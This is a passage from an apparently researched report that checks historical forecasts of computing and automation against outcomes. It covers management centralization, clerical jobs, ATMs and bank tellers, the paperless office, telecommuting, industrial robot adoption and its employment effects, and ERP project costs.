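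Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed 16 studies in 1993, of which seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. At a shoe manufacturer, for example, new systems for merchandising and production planning cut clerical staff by 17% and increased managerial staff by more than 22%. The nine studies were somewhat stronger as a group, but the reviewers did not conclude that either group was right. Among other problems, only one of the seven studies that pointed to a decline had defined "middle management".

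They argued that the findings conflict because the effect depends on who controls the computers. Executives tend to use them to employ fewer managers and to avoid relying on information that subordinates can filter or distort. Middle managers in charge of their own computing tend to use it to expand their units, because their pay and status rise with unit size. The effect also depends on how routine the managers' work is, since a computer can more easily replace someone who compiles reports than someone who handles unfamiliar problems. Blau's study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers fits this account, since decisions tended to be decentralized when computers were in the plants and centralized when they were at head office.

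### Information pushes decisions down, communication pulls them up

The most informative later study, *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014), argued that economists had wrongly treated computing as one thing. Some systems make it easier to find things out, while others make it easier to ask somebody else, and the two should have opposite effects on how centralized decisions are.

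Their theory treats a hierarchy as a way to limit how much workers must learn. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to a manager. Training workers to solve more problems is expensive, but so is the time managers spend answering questions. The number of workers one manager can handle is the manager's working time divided by the time each worker's questions take. As an invented example, suppose each worker meets ten problems in an eight-hour day.

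| Situation | Problems passed up | Manager's time per question | Workers per manager | Managers for 120 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 12 minutes | 20 | 6 |
| Information becomes cheaper | 1 | 12 minutes | 40 | 3 |
| Communication becomes cheaper | 4 | 8 minutes | 15 | 8 |

When information is easier to get, workers can solve more problems alone, so decisions move down and the firm needs fewer managers. When communication is easier, training workers for rare problems is less worthwhile, so they ask managers more often and decisions move up. In that case, the effect on the number of managers is uncertain. If the workers in the last row passed three problems up to managers instead of four, the firm would still need six managers.

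Leavitt and Whisler had forecast that the same cause would reduce the number of managers and increase central control. In this model, the change that most reliably reduces the number of managers also decentralizes decisions, and the change that centralizes decisions may require more managers.

To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues combined interviews with plant managers at manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries with survey data on the firms' technology from 2000 to 2006. The managers said how far they could decide on investment, hiring, new products and marketing without asking headquarters. The researchers treated ERP systems as technology that made information easier for these managers to get, and intranets, the private networks that link a company's sites, as technology that made communication easier.

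In the 2013 version of the paper, plant managers with ERP had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than similar managers without it, while those with intranets had about 0.19 less. If autonomy follows a bell curve, a difference of that size would move an average plant manager about eight places in a ranking of 100. Software for computer-aided design and manufacturing was associated with more autonomy for factory-floor workers and more people reporting directly to each plant manager. The estimated effect of intranets on workers' autonomy was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

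Firms that already delegate a lot might be more likely to buy ERP. The researchers therefore used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader SAP was founded, as a substitute for ERP adoption. Firms closer to Walldorf adopted ERP more often, for reasons that probably had little to do with delegation. For intranets, the researchers used national differences in the price of leased telephone lines. Both methods supported the original findings, but they admitted that the substitutes predicted adoption less strongly than they wanted, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

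The technologies' opposite effects are evidence against two simple explanations of why computers mattered. Both technologies should have centralized decisions if the main reason was that they helped headquarters monitor people, or decentralized them if it was that they helped plants coordinate with one another. The study covers only manufacturing, and only systems that hardly existed when Drucker gave his first verdict, so it can't show what mainframes did in the 1960s.

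No single forecast about "computers" and centralization could be right, because ERP and intranets had opposite effects on plant managers' autonomy. The two estimates almost exactly cancel out, so a firm that installed both would on average see no change. The number of computers per employee, which many earlier studies had used, had no clear relationship with autonomy either. A forecaster in 1958 would have had to predict whether access to information would improve faster than communication, in which firms, and who would control the machines.

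Leavitt had moved some way towards this view within five years. In *The Manager Of Tomorrow* (1963) he still expected more information at the center to mean bigger decisions there. But he now thought it had been naive to look for one ideal form of organization, and expected a company to organize its research differently from its factories.

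## Did office automation eliminate clerical jobs and paper?

Office automation eventually reduced both clerical jobs and paper, but much later than most forecasters expected. American offices used more paper each decade until about 2000, and the number of clerical workers started to fall only after 2007.

Clerical workers include typists, secretaries, bookkeepers, file clerks and bank tellers. They made up just under one in ten American workers in 1940 and one in five by 1980, according to the National Research Council's *Recent Trends in Clerical Employment* (1987). The first office computers did not stop this growth. Riche (1982), an economist at the US Department of Labor, recalled frequent predictions that mainframes would displace large numbers of clerks. The RAND panel's forecast of 25% displacement by 1975 was one of them. Instead, the number of clerical workers rose from about 10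 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980.

Then the microprocessor made computers cheap and small enough for every desk, and people again predicted job losses. *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada* (Zeman, 1979) summarized the argument that the chip was spreading seven to ten times faster than any earlier technology, so the job losses people had wrongly expected in the 1950s would arrive in the 1980s.

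### The alarm in Europe

In a 1978 report to the French president, the officials Simon Nora and Alain Minc forecast that 30% of bank and insurance staff would be redundant within ten years. French unions used the figure to argue for a 35-hour week. Two critics, Carré and La Moigne, calculated that the same percentage across all services would put nearly 4 million of 12 million workers out of a job and bring French unemployment to more than 5 million by 1985. The national statistics office's most pessimistic projection was 2.7 million, and the actual figure was about 2.4 million.

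In Britain, Clive Jenkins and Barry Sherman predicted in *The Collapse of Work* (1979) that five million people would be unemployed by 1990. Jenkins had an interest in raising alarm, since he led a white-collar union whose posters claimed "one chip can replace 800 white collars". Zeman collected several other British forecasts from around the same time.

| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
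| Nora and Minc, 1978 | 30% of French bank and insurance staff redundant | 1988 | Both industries employed more people than in 1978 |
| University of Warwick, 1978 | 10% UK unemployment | 1982 | 10.7% |
| Barron and Curnow, 1979 | 16% UK unemployment | 1990 | 7.1% |
| Jenkins and Sherman, 1979 | 5 million UK unemployed, or 25% | 1990 | About 2 million, or 7.1% |
| Stonier, 1979 | At most 10% of the population in work | About 2009 | Nearly half of the UK population |

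The Warwick forecast came true, but it covered only four years, and the UK had a deep recession in 1980–81. British unemployment peaked at just under 12% in 1984 and then fell while computers spread faster than ever. Zeman calculated that Canada would have 2.5 million unemployed by 1990 if it followed the path Jenkins and Sherman predicted, but it had about 1.2 million.

There was already evidence against the fear of job losses in the industries where that fear was strongest. French researchers who studied banking, insurance and accounting expected to find that employment had fallen, but it had grown between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, at about half the rate of the volume of services. At that ratio, if the volume doubles, staff grow by 50% and each employee handles a third more work.

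### How Leontief and Duchin turned computers into job numbers

The most elaborate forecast came from the United States. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), the economists Leontief and Duchin used input-output analysis, a method for tracing how much every industry needs from every other. Leontief had won a Nobel prize for developing it. Their calculation went roughly as follows:

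1. They built one table, A, of what each of 89 industries buys from the others per dollar of output. Another table, L, gave the number of workers in each occupation that an industry employs per dollar of output.
2. They assumed how far computers would change both tables. A typist with a word processor would need 80% less time for the same work, and 70% of typists would have one by 1990. Together these assumptions cut the typists needed per dollar of output by 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.
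3. They took final demand, y, mostly from official forecasts. This is what households, governments and foreign customers buy.
4. They calculated each industry's output, x. Output has to cover final demand and the purchases of other industries, so x = Ax + y, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. An insurer that sells more policies needs more computers, whose maker needs more chips, and the formula adds up the whole chain.
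5. They multiplied output by workers per dollar, so jobs = Lx.

The second step was less drastic for secretaries. Leontief and Duchin assumed that 24% of them typed full time and the rest typed for a fifth of the day, so typing took up about 39% of all secretaries' time. Word processors would therefore save 0.39 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 22%, of secretarial labor. Linked office systems would save more.

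Leontief and Duchin's model first projected a need for more workers than the country would have, so they also ran a version with demand scaled down to match the labor force. In that version, total employment grew by 34% between 1982 and 1995, while clerical employment fell by 1.4% and the number of secretaries fell by 7%.

Gimlin and Rule (1996), in *Computing and Social Change*, quote the study's best-known estimate, that the economy would need over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 and over 20 million fewer in 2000 than if it made the same goods with older technology. These figures are easy to misread as forecasts of job losses. Leontief and Duchin did not expect dramatic unemployment by 2000, though they said this depended on how well the economy adjusted.

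The equations were sound, but the results depended on the second step's assumptions. The 80% saving came from a trade magazine article that said word processors raised output by 500 to 1,000%. Leontief and Duchin also cited a research organization where the saving was only 20%. With that figure, the cut in typists would have been 14% instead of 56%. They also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work, although easier redrafting encourages people to redraft more.

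The model also allowed productivity gains only from computers. Farms used few computers, so the model projected that feeding a growing population would require 46% more farmers by 1995, even though their number had been falling for decades. A panel writing in the National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) considered this the study's most serious defect. The panel also objected that the model did not allow for cheaper clerical work increasing demand for that work.

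A team led by David Roessner at Georgia Tech made the same mistake about demand. They projected that office automation could displace as much as 40% of the clerical workforce in finance and insurance between 1980 and 2000. Their most likely case for banking assumed that the workload would grow linearly by 82%, regardless of prices, while the labor needed for each task fell by 59%. A bank with 100 clerks would then need about 75 (182 × 0.41). The projection depended on voice recognition and optical scanning being in widespread use by 1992 and on software that could write itself by 1998. Dependable dictation arrived in the 2010s, and programs that write software well in the 2020s.

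### The cautious forecast

The US government was more optimistic. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 1982 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected up to 31% more jobs in 1990 than in 1978, with unemployment between 4% and 6%. Employment grew by 24%, and unemployment in 1990 was 5.6%.

The best forecast of clerical work was less optimistic than the Bureau's and less gloomy than Leontief and Duchin's. *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986), a report by a National Research Council panel on women's employment, predicted slower clerical growth but no mass job loss. Its "most plausible worst case" was that clerical jobs would grow by 10.5% between 1982 and 1995, about half as fast as all jobs.

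| Forecast for 1982–95 | Clerical jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | +26.5% | +28% |
| Research Council panel's worst case | +10.5% | +22.2% |
| Leontief and Duchin | −1.4% | +34% |
| Actual, 1983–95 | +12% | +24% |

The actual figures start in 1983 because that year's new categories moved cashiers out of clerical work. Counting cashiers as clerical workers raises actual clerical growth to about 15%. The panel's worst case was therefore slightly too gloomy but much closer than the other two forecasts, which missed by more than ten percentage points in opposite directions. The panel also said that clerical work's share of employment would fall by at most two percentage points, and it fell by 1.6.

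The panel's reasons held up as well. It argued that new machines take years to spread and often can't replace people's skills as fully as their designers hope. It expected keyboards to remain the main way to enter data, and linking different systems to stay difficult. Above all, it expected employers to use much of the productivity gain to offer new or better services instead of cutting staff. The panel admitted it could be wrong about this, and warned that if employers put all the gains into cutting costs, the effect on employment "could be severe".

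### Secretaries

The Bureau's optimism led it to mistakenly project growth in the number of secretaries from 1988 to 2000. It expected the number to rise by 385,000 from about 2.9 million, but it fell by 59,000. The projected level for 2000 was still only about 16% too high.

Official forecasters had good reason to expect growth, since secretaries had survived the electric typewriter, the photocopier and the first word processors. But in the 1990s managers and professionals got their own computers and began to type their own letters, keep their own diaries and send email. An employer could then do without a secretary even if the secretary typed no faster than before.

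Leontief and Duchin did better here. They projected that the number of secretaries and typists would fall by 7% between 1982 and 1995. In the Bureau's household survey, the number of secretaries, typists and stenographers fell further, from 4.9 million in 1983 to about 4 million in 1995, though some of this drop was only secretaries being retitled as administrative assistants. Leontief and Duchin were also close on cashiers, projecting growth of 39%, compared with actual growth of 36% between 1983 and 1995.

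### Bank tellers and cash machines

The first cash machine opened in London in 1967, and American banks began to install them two years later. Machines that could dispense cash at any hour seemed certain to replace bank tellers. Leontief and Duchin projected that the number of American tellers would fall from 494,000 in 1982 to 404,000 in 1995. The Bureau of Labor Statistics at first expected strong growth in teller jobs, but by the mid-1990s it projected a fall from 559,000 in 1994 to 407,000 in 2005.

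Both projections of decline were wrong. Banks employed about 600,000 tellers in 2005, more than before cash machines became common. The economist James Bessen's explanation is that the machines made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. For every 100 urban branches with 2,000 tellers in 1988, there were 143 with about 1,860 in 2004, so new branches made up for most but not all of the urban losses. The remaining tellers also spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

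Cash machines may be only part of the reason banks opened new branches. During the same period, states and then Congress lifted restrictions on where banks could open branches, and banks competed for customers by being nearby. Without deregulation, the machines might have reduced the number of tellers much earlier.

The number of branches peaked in 2009. Customers then moved to online and mobile banking, and by 2023 there were only about 350,000 tellers. Optimists about automation cite the forty years to about 2010, when cash machines did not eliminate the teller, while pessimists point to the job's decline since then, and both are right about the period they cite. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks and made branches cheaper, but phones removed much of the need for branches. A forecaster in 1980 who predicted far fewer tellers by 2023 would have been right, but the cash machine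 did not cause the decline.

### The paperless office

In a June 1975 *Business Week* article on the office of the future, George Pake, who ran Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, expected that by 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and use them to call up documents and mail. This forecast was accurate. Pake said he didn't know how much printed paper he would still want, but Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little predicted that business use of paper for records and correspondence would be declining by 1980 and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990.

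The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates how much office paper Americans throw away or recycle, which is a fair guide to how much they use. The total was 4.0 million tons in 1980, 6.4 million in 1990 and 7.4 million in 2000. By 2010 it had dropped to a little over 5 million. Giuliano was forecasting only five years ahead, and the decline he predicted began about twenty years late.

Pake was right about the equipment, which was one reason for the extra paper. Laser printers and cheap copiers let anyone produce a clean document in seconds, and people printed what they received on screen. *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2001), Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper's study of offices, reported that introducing email increased an organization's paper use by 40% on average. It also found that people preferred paper for reading closely, comparing documents and making notes. Paper use fell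 only when screens improved, laptops and phones made documents portable, and banks, courts and tax offices accepted electronic versions.

### Working from home

If office work was information on a screen, people could do it anywhere. Jack Nilles coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973. In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler described an "electronic cottage" and considered how society would change if 10 to 20% of the workforce moved home over the next 20 to 30 years. This was a hypothetical, not quite a forecast. The Census Bureau found that 2.3% of American workers mainly worked at home in 1980, 3.3% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2019.

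In 1993, the US Department of Transportation forecast that the number of telecommuters would grow from 2 million in 1992 to between 7.5 and 15 million in 2002. Whether this came true depends on who is counted as a telecommuter. In May 2001, 19.8 million Americans usually did some work at home at least once a week, but half of them were employees taking home unpaid work and many others were self-employed. Only about 3.4 million were employees with a formal arrangement to be paid for working at home. This group is the closest match to what the department meant by telecommuters, and it was less than half the size of the lower estimate.

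The pandemic of 2020 sent office workers home within weeks. The share who mainly worked at home reached 17.9% in 2021, which was within Toffler's range but at least ten years later than he forecast. The necessary laptops, fast connections and video calls had existed for years, but most employers had never had to find out whether their staff could work without an office until the pandemic forced them to.

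Forecasters disagreed about whether remote work would last. In early 2021 David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, called it an "aberration" to correct as soon as possible. The freelancing company Upwork predicted in December 2020 that 36.2 million Americans would work remotely by 2025. Solomon was wrong about the economy as a whole, since 13.8% of workers still mainly worked at home in 2023. Upwork's forecast looks nearly right if it counted everyone who works at home for at least part of the week (35.5 million people in early 2024), but it was about double the actual number if it counted only people who never go to the office.

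### Direction, size or timing?

Forecasters who expected clerical work to decline were right about the direction but wrong about the size and timing. Clerical work's share of American jobs fell from 16.3% in 1983 to 13.8% in 2000. Under later, slightly broader categories, the number of office and administrative workers was about 19.5 million in both 2003 and 2007 and had dropped below 17 million by 2023, although total employment had grown. Leontief and Duchin forecast that clerical work's share of employment would fall by 4.4 percentage points between 1982 and 1995, almost three times the actual loss. The number of workers fell more than a decade after 1995.

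The forecasts of mass unemployment were much too high, and they remain so even if given more time to come true. Jenkins and Sherman expected British unemployment to rise by about twenty percentage points, but it was less than two points higher in 1990 than in 1979. In 2019, after forty years of computer chips, it was 3.8%.

Shrinking occupations did not lead to mass unemployment partly because much of the work moved to other people. In *How computer automation affects occupations*, Bessen found that American occupations that use computers have grown faster than others since 1980, even when the work is routine. But these occupations have taken work from others, and the new jobs require skills that are costly to learn. Similarly, Paul Osterman's study of American industries in the 1970s, which the National Academies panel reviewed, found that industries cut clerks and managers after buying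 computers, then refilled some of the jobs a few years later, though not necessarily with the people who had lost them.

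## Did industrial robots spread and displace workers as forecast?

Industrial robots spread through American factories far more slowly than forecasters expected in the early 1980s. They replaced far fewer workers than the popular forecasts had predicted, mostly in the industries and regions that the better studies had identified.

### What counts as a robot

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves parts or tools through a set sequence of motions. The definition that the US trade association adopted in 1979 requires it to be "reprogrammable" and "multifunctional", so that a user can give it a new task without rebuilding it. This excludes simple mechanical transfer devices, which some earlier American counts had included. The Japanese industry used a much broader definition (Hunt and Hunt 1983, *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*), so Japanese and American totals from those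 years are hard to compare.

Counts of American robots were also inconsistent. Ayres and Miller (1981), in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, collected estimates that put the US total at 2,400 at the end of 1977 but 1,600 a year later. The Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987) says the trade association reported shipments of 5,137 robots for 1984, while the Commerce Department reported 6,534. Today's standard source, the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics Industrial Robots*, uses sales data from nearly all suppliers, but its figure for robots still in use is an estimate.

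### The forecasts for 1990

Hunt and Hunt estimated from sales that about 7,000 robots were at work in American factories at the end of 1982. Their estimate agrees with figures from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which put the world total at about 50,000 and the American share at 14%.

Most forecasts for 1990 came from people with a stake in the industry. Hunt and Hunt, two economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, gathered the main ones from the trade association, from the investment analysts Paul Aron and Laura Conigliaro, from Joseph Engelberger, who ran the leading robot maker, and from a Delphi study in which most of the experts worked for firms that used robots. Hunt and Hunt then forecast 50,000 to 100,000 robots themselves.

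The actual number of robots was about 37,000, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). The table also includes three naive forecasts, which start from 7,000 robots in 1982 and apply a constant growth rate for eight years.

| Forecast | US robots in 1990 | Multiple of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Engelberger; Delphi study | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.3 |
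| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 |
| Trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Naive: robots' own growth in the 1970s continues (35% a year) | 77,000 | 2.1 |
| Naive: robots spread as fast as computers had (25%) | 42,000 | 1.1 |
| Naive: robots spread as fast as numerically controlled machine tools had (15%) | 21,000 | 0.6 |
| Outcome | 37,000 | 1.0 |

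Every forecast was too high, by much more than the differences between robot counts could explain. Hunt and Hunt came closest, but even the bottom of their range was 35% above the outcome. They would have done better to rely on their own evidence. The growth rates for computers and for numerically controlled machine tools (lathes and drills that follow coded instructions) come from their first chapter, where they used them to show that new production technology spreads slowly, but they still forecast growth of 30 to 40% a year for robots.

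For four years this looked right. By the trade association's count, manufacturers shipped about 20,600 robots from 1983 to 1986, which would have brought the total to nearly 28,000 if few were exported or scrapped. That is slightly faster than 40% annual growth. Over the next four years, growth averaged only about 8% a year. The trade association put the total at 158,000 in 2005, according to Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*, so the highest forecasts came true about 15 years late.

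### Counting tasks or counting sales

The most alarming forecasts of the time were about jobs. Pat Choate, in a study quoted by Hunt and Hunt, expected automation and foreign competition to displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and the same number of service workers, many of them by the late 1980s. American manufacturing employed about 19 million people in 1980 and still employed nearly 18 million in 1990. Optimistic forecasts were no more accurate. *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 Americans would be making robots by 1990, more than the whole car industry employed in 1982, but robot makers had 1,345 employees in 1989, according to the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*.

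Ayres and Miller made a more careful forecast. They asked firms that used robots what share of the work in various occupations a robot could do, and got 16 responses. On average, the firms thought that existing robots could do 27% of welders' jobs and 10% of assemblers' jobs, and that robots with simple sight and touch could do 49% and 30%. Extrapolating from such answers to all of manufacturing, Ayres and Miller concluded that existing robots could eventually replace about one million semi-skilled workers, and the improved ones three million out of eight million. They thought this would take at least twenty years.

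These are capability forecasts, like the later scores for how automatable each occupation is. They put an upper limit on displacement but are little help in predicting how much will happen by a given year. The magazine writer David Breskin's *Industrial Robots* credited researchers at the same university, Carnegie Mellon, with the far bolder claim that only a few million of 24 million industrial jobs would remain by 2010. Manufacturing alone still employed 11.5 million Americans that year. Ayres and Miller themselves had written that robots might "conceivably" replace almost all semi-skilled factory workers by 2025. That did not happen either, as American employers still had nearly two million assemblers in the mid-2020s.

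Hunt and Hunt worked in the opposite direction:

1. They forecast how many robots each industry would buy for welding, painting, assembly and other uses.
2. They assumed from interviews that one robot replaces one worker per shift. With two shifts a day, each robot displaces two jobs.
3. They multiplied. Between 50,000 and 100,000 robots would displace 100,000 to 200,000 jobs.
4. They divided by employment in each occupation. Robots would take over 27 to 37% of painters' jobs in the car industry but at most 1% of all manufacturing jobs.

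This method could not produce estimates in the millions, because nobody in the industry expected more than 150,000 robots. At two jobs per robot, that many would displace 300,000 workers. The actual number of robots was 37,000, which gives about 74,000 jobs displaced.

Starting from sales also forced Hunt and Hunt to ask why a plant manager would buy a robot. The Delphi experts reported that firms wanted their money back within two or three years. The payback period is

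years to pay back = installed cost ÷ (yearly wages saved − yearly running cost).

A typical robot for tending a machine cost $125,000 installed, including $55,000 for the robot itself. The rest went on such things as design, conveyors, safety rails and lost production during start-up. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker costs $30,000 a year and the robot costs $10,000 a year to run. In a plant with two shifts, the robot replaces two workers, saves $50,000 a year and pays for itself in 2.5 years. In a plant with one shift, it saves $20,000 a year and takes more than six years to pay for itself, so the manager won't buy it. A survey of tasks counts the jobs in both plants as replaceable, because the robot can do the work equally well in either.

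BXA blamed slow American adoption partly on a plentiful supply of semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots. Japan and Germany, where labor was scarcer, bought robots faster, and by 1991 Japan had 176,000 robots. Robots' inability to do the work was therefore not the main reason the American forecasts failed.

### General Motors

Hunt and Hunt based their forecast for the car industry on the plans of robot buyers, the biggest of which was General Motors (GM). GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 5,000 by 1985, 10,000 by 1988 and 14,000 by 1990. More than a third of the 1990 total would do assembly work, which robots could not yet do reliably at a reasonable cost. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that GM would have to install 64% of the 14,000 robots after 1985 and called the later goals challenging. Yet they forecast 15,000 to 25,000 robots for the whole American car industry, a range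 that allowed for firms missing or exceeding their announced plans by only about a quarter.

GM lost $763 million in 1980, and its chairman, Roger Smith, returned from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate, as Armstrong and Shah recount in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with a planned 4,000 robots, but it closed the plant ten years later. GM spent $42 billion on new and re-equipped factories between 1980 and 1987, according to a University of Texas account of its automation drive.

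GM's showpiece was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which cost $500 million and opened in 1985 with 260 robots, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. Some of the robots smashed cars, tore each other apart or sprayed paint everywhere, and the computers produced more data than workers had time to read. Many of GM's new plants ran below capacity for a year or more, according to the University of Texas' *Results*.

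Meanwhile, Toyota managers ran an old GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. They installed little new technology, but they simplified job categories, organized workers into teams and let them stop the line when they saw a fault. NUMMI became as productive as GM's high-tech factories, according to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*. This suggests that GM had overrated what robots could add without changes in how people worked. However, GM was also in the middle of a huge reorganization. It had just abolished two of its manufacturing divisions, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail*, and that alone could have disrupted production.

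Carmakers then cancelled $90 million of orders with GMFanuc, GM's robot-making joint venture, citing slow sales and a lack of cash. GMFanuc's revenue fell to a low of $103 million in 1987. If GM had reached its goal of 14,000 robots, it would have owned 38% of all the robots in the country in 1990. A plan is better evidence than a survey of what machines could do, but GM's plan depended on technology and profits it didn't have yet.

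GM cut more than 1,000 jobs at its Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, as it scaled back its plans for electric vehicles, then installed about 50 robots there, according to the Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots*. The order matters because robots and layoffs in the same factory can look like cause and effect even when weak sales explain most of the layoffs.

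### Later forecasts of robot sales

Better data did not make sales much easier to forecast several years ahead. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* projected that Japanese sales would recover to 43,000 robots by 2002. Sales reached almost 47,000 in 2000 and then fell to 28,400 in 2001, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe*. They were about 25,000 in 2002, so the projection was about 70% too high. In 2018 the International Federation of Robotics forecast about 630,000 installations worldwide for 2021, but the actual number was about 517,000. The pandemic caused part of the shortfall, but sales had already fallen in 2019.

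The International Federation of Robotics' latest short-range forecast was too low. The Federation expected installations to grow by 6% in 2025, from 542,000 to 575,000, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, and the number in use reached 5 million, according to the Federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The forecast was only about 4% below the actual total, but installations rose by nearly twice as much as expected.

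China accounted for most of the surprise. It installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* that American factories installed nearly 38,500 and Japanese factories installed 36,200, 19% fewer than Japan's total the year before. Japan installed fewer robots in 2025 than in 1997. The International Federation of Robotics expects Chinese installations to grow by 5 to 10% a year through 2029, which would mean roughly 430,000 to 520,000 in that year.

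### What robots did to jobs

Economists could measure the effects only once robots were common, and the two best-known studies reached different conclusions.

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. A thriving industry may buy robots because it is thriving, which would make robots look better for jobs than they are. They therefore also predicted each industry's robot use from the share of its 1980 work made up of tasks that robots could later do. They estimated that robots lowered prices and added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell.

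In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. For example, if car plants employ 10% of a zone's workers and the car industry adds 20 robots per 1,000 workers, the zone's exposure rises by 2 robots per 1,000 workers. To avoid picking up purely American trends, they predicted American robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in five European countries.

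They found that one more robot per 1,000 workers in a zone cut the share of people in work there by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other zones. After allowing for trade between zones, which spreads the gains from cheaper goods, they estimated that the national share fell by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42%. This amounts to about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 3.3 per robot. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, quote a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points from an earlier version of the study.

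The studies' results differ partly because they cover different workers. When robots make an industry's goods cheaper, the industry sells more and may keep its workers, which may be why Graetz and Michaels found no loss of hours there. Acemoglu and Restrepo counted all workers in an area, including shop and construction workers whose customers had lost their wages. That may also be why their figure is higher than Hunt and Hunt's two jobs per robot, which covered only the tasks a robot took over.

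The effects also differed by country. In *German Robots* (2017), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot in Germany eliminated two manufacturing jobs, the same number Hunt and Hunt had assumed, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. The two leading studies compared places or industries with more robots to those with fewer, so neither observed a national effect directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to derive a national total from local losses, which makes their local estimate more reliable than their national one. Even the national figure is small compared with the 2.9 million manufacturing jobs that the United States lost between 1993 and 2007.

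### Who saw where the losses would fall

Ayres and Miller, like Hunt and Hunt, forecast concentrated job losses. Ayres and Miller thought the change "hardly catastrophic" for the country but warned that non-white workers would suffer disproportionately and that unrest was possible in particular places. Nearly half the production workers in metalworking lived in the five Great Lakes states, New York and California. Hunt and Hunt forecast that Michigan would lose jobs to robots at about twice the national rate, with three-quarters of its losses in the car industry.

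The forecasts were right about which industries and regions would have the most robots. By the mid-1980s, about 40% of American robots were in the Great Lakes region, according to the Chicago Fed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the car industry had by far the most robots and that the industrial Midwest was among the regions most exposed to them.

The two teams disagreed about who would bear the losses. Ayres and Miller doubted that firms could shrink just by not replacing workers who left, because only 1 to 3% of metalworkers were leaving. But those government figures were monthly, so the yearly rate was about twelve times higher. Hunt and Hunt thought that normal turnover would protect most existing workers and that young people would find "more and more factory gates closed". Dauth and colleagues found this pattern in Germany, where workers in industries that bought robots mostly kept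 their jobs and firms hired fewer young people.

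## Did company-wide software deliver what its business cases promised?

Most companies that installed ERP software seem to have benefited from it, but usually less and later than they had been led to expect. The typical project cost roughly what the company had budgeted, but a small minority cost several times as much.

Before enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, a large company kept its data in dozens or even hundreds of separate programs, and staff retyped figures from one into another. An ERP system replaces these with linked programs that share one database. In *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System*, Davenport (1998) describes a sales representative in Paris who takes an order for an American computer maker. The system checks the customer's credit, schedules the shipment, reserves parts from stock, orders any that are missing and books assembly time at a factory in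 Taiwan. It also credits the representative's commission and updates the company's accounts.

A company that adopts company-wide (ERP) software has to work the way the software does. SAP's R/3 package had more than 3,000 tables for adapting it to a firm's practices, and Dell spent over a year going through them. Davenport thought that ERP projects failed mainly because the software's logic clashed with the company's way of doing business, and only secondarily for technical reasons.

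### Three forecasts in one document

Promoters in the 1990s promised smaller inventories, fewer staff, faster closing of the accounts and a single version of the company's data. A writer in Datamation, a computing trade magazine, recalled that every ERP project he had seen was justified by promises of higher productivity, smaller inventories and other efficiencies. Some buyers did succeed. Fujitsu Microelectronics cut the time it took to close its books from eight days to four, according to Davenport, and the software maker Autodesk, which had taken two weeks to deliver an order, began shipping 98% of orders within a day. But these were showcase customers, so their results are weak evidence of what an average buyer could expect.

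Managers seeking money for company-wide software write a business case that forecasts what the system will cost, when it will be ready and what it will save. In *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) put the cost of a typical installation at about $15 million, of which 60% went on consulting and only 16% on software licences. Installation took 21 months on average.

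### Cost

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 IT projects, including ERP systems. Most were American, and 92% belonged to public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one in six projects had overruns averaging 200%.

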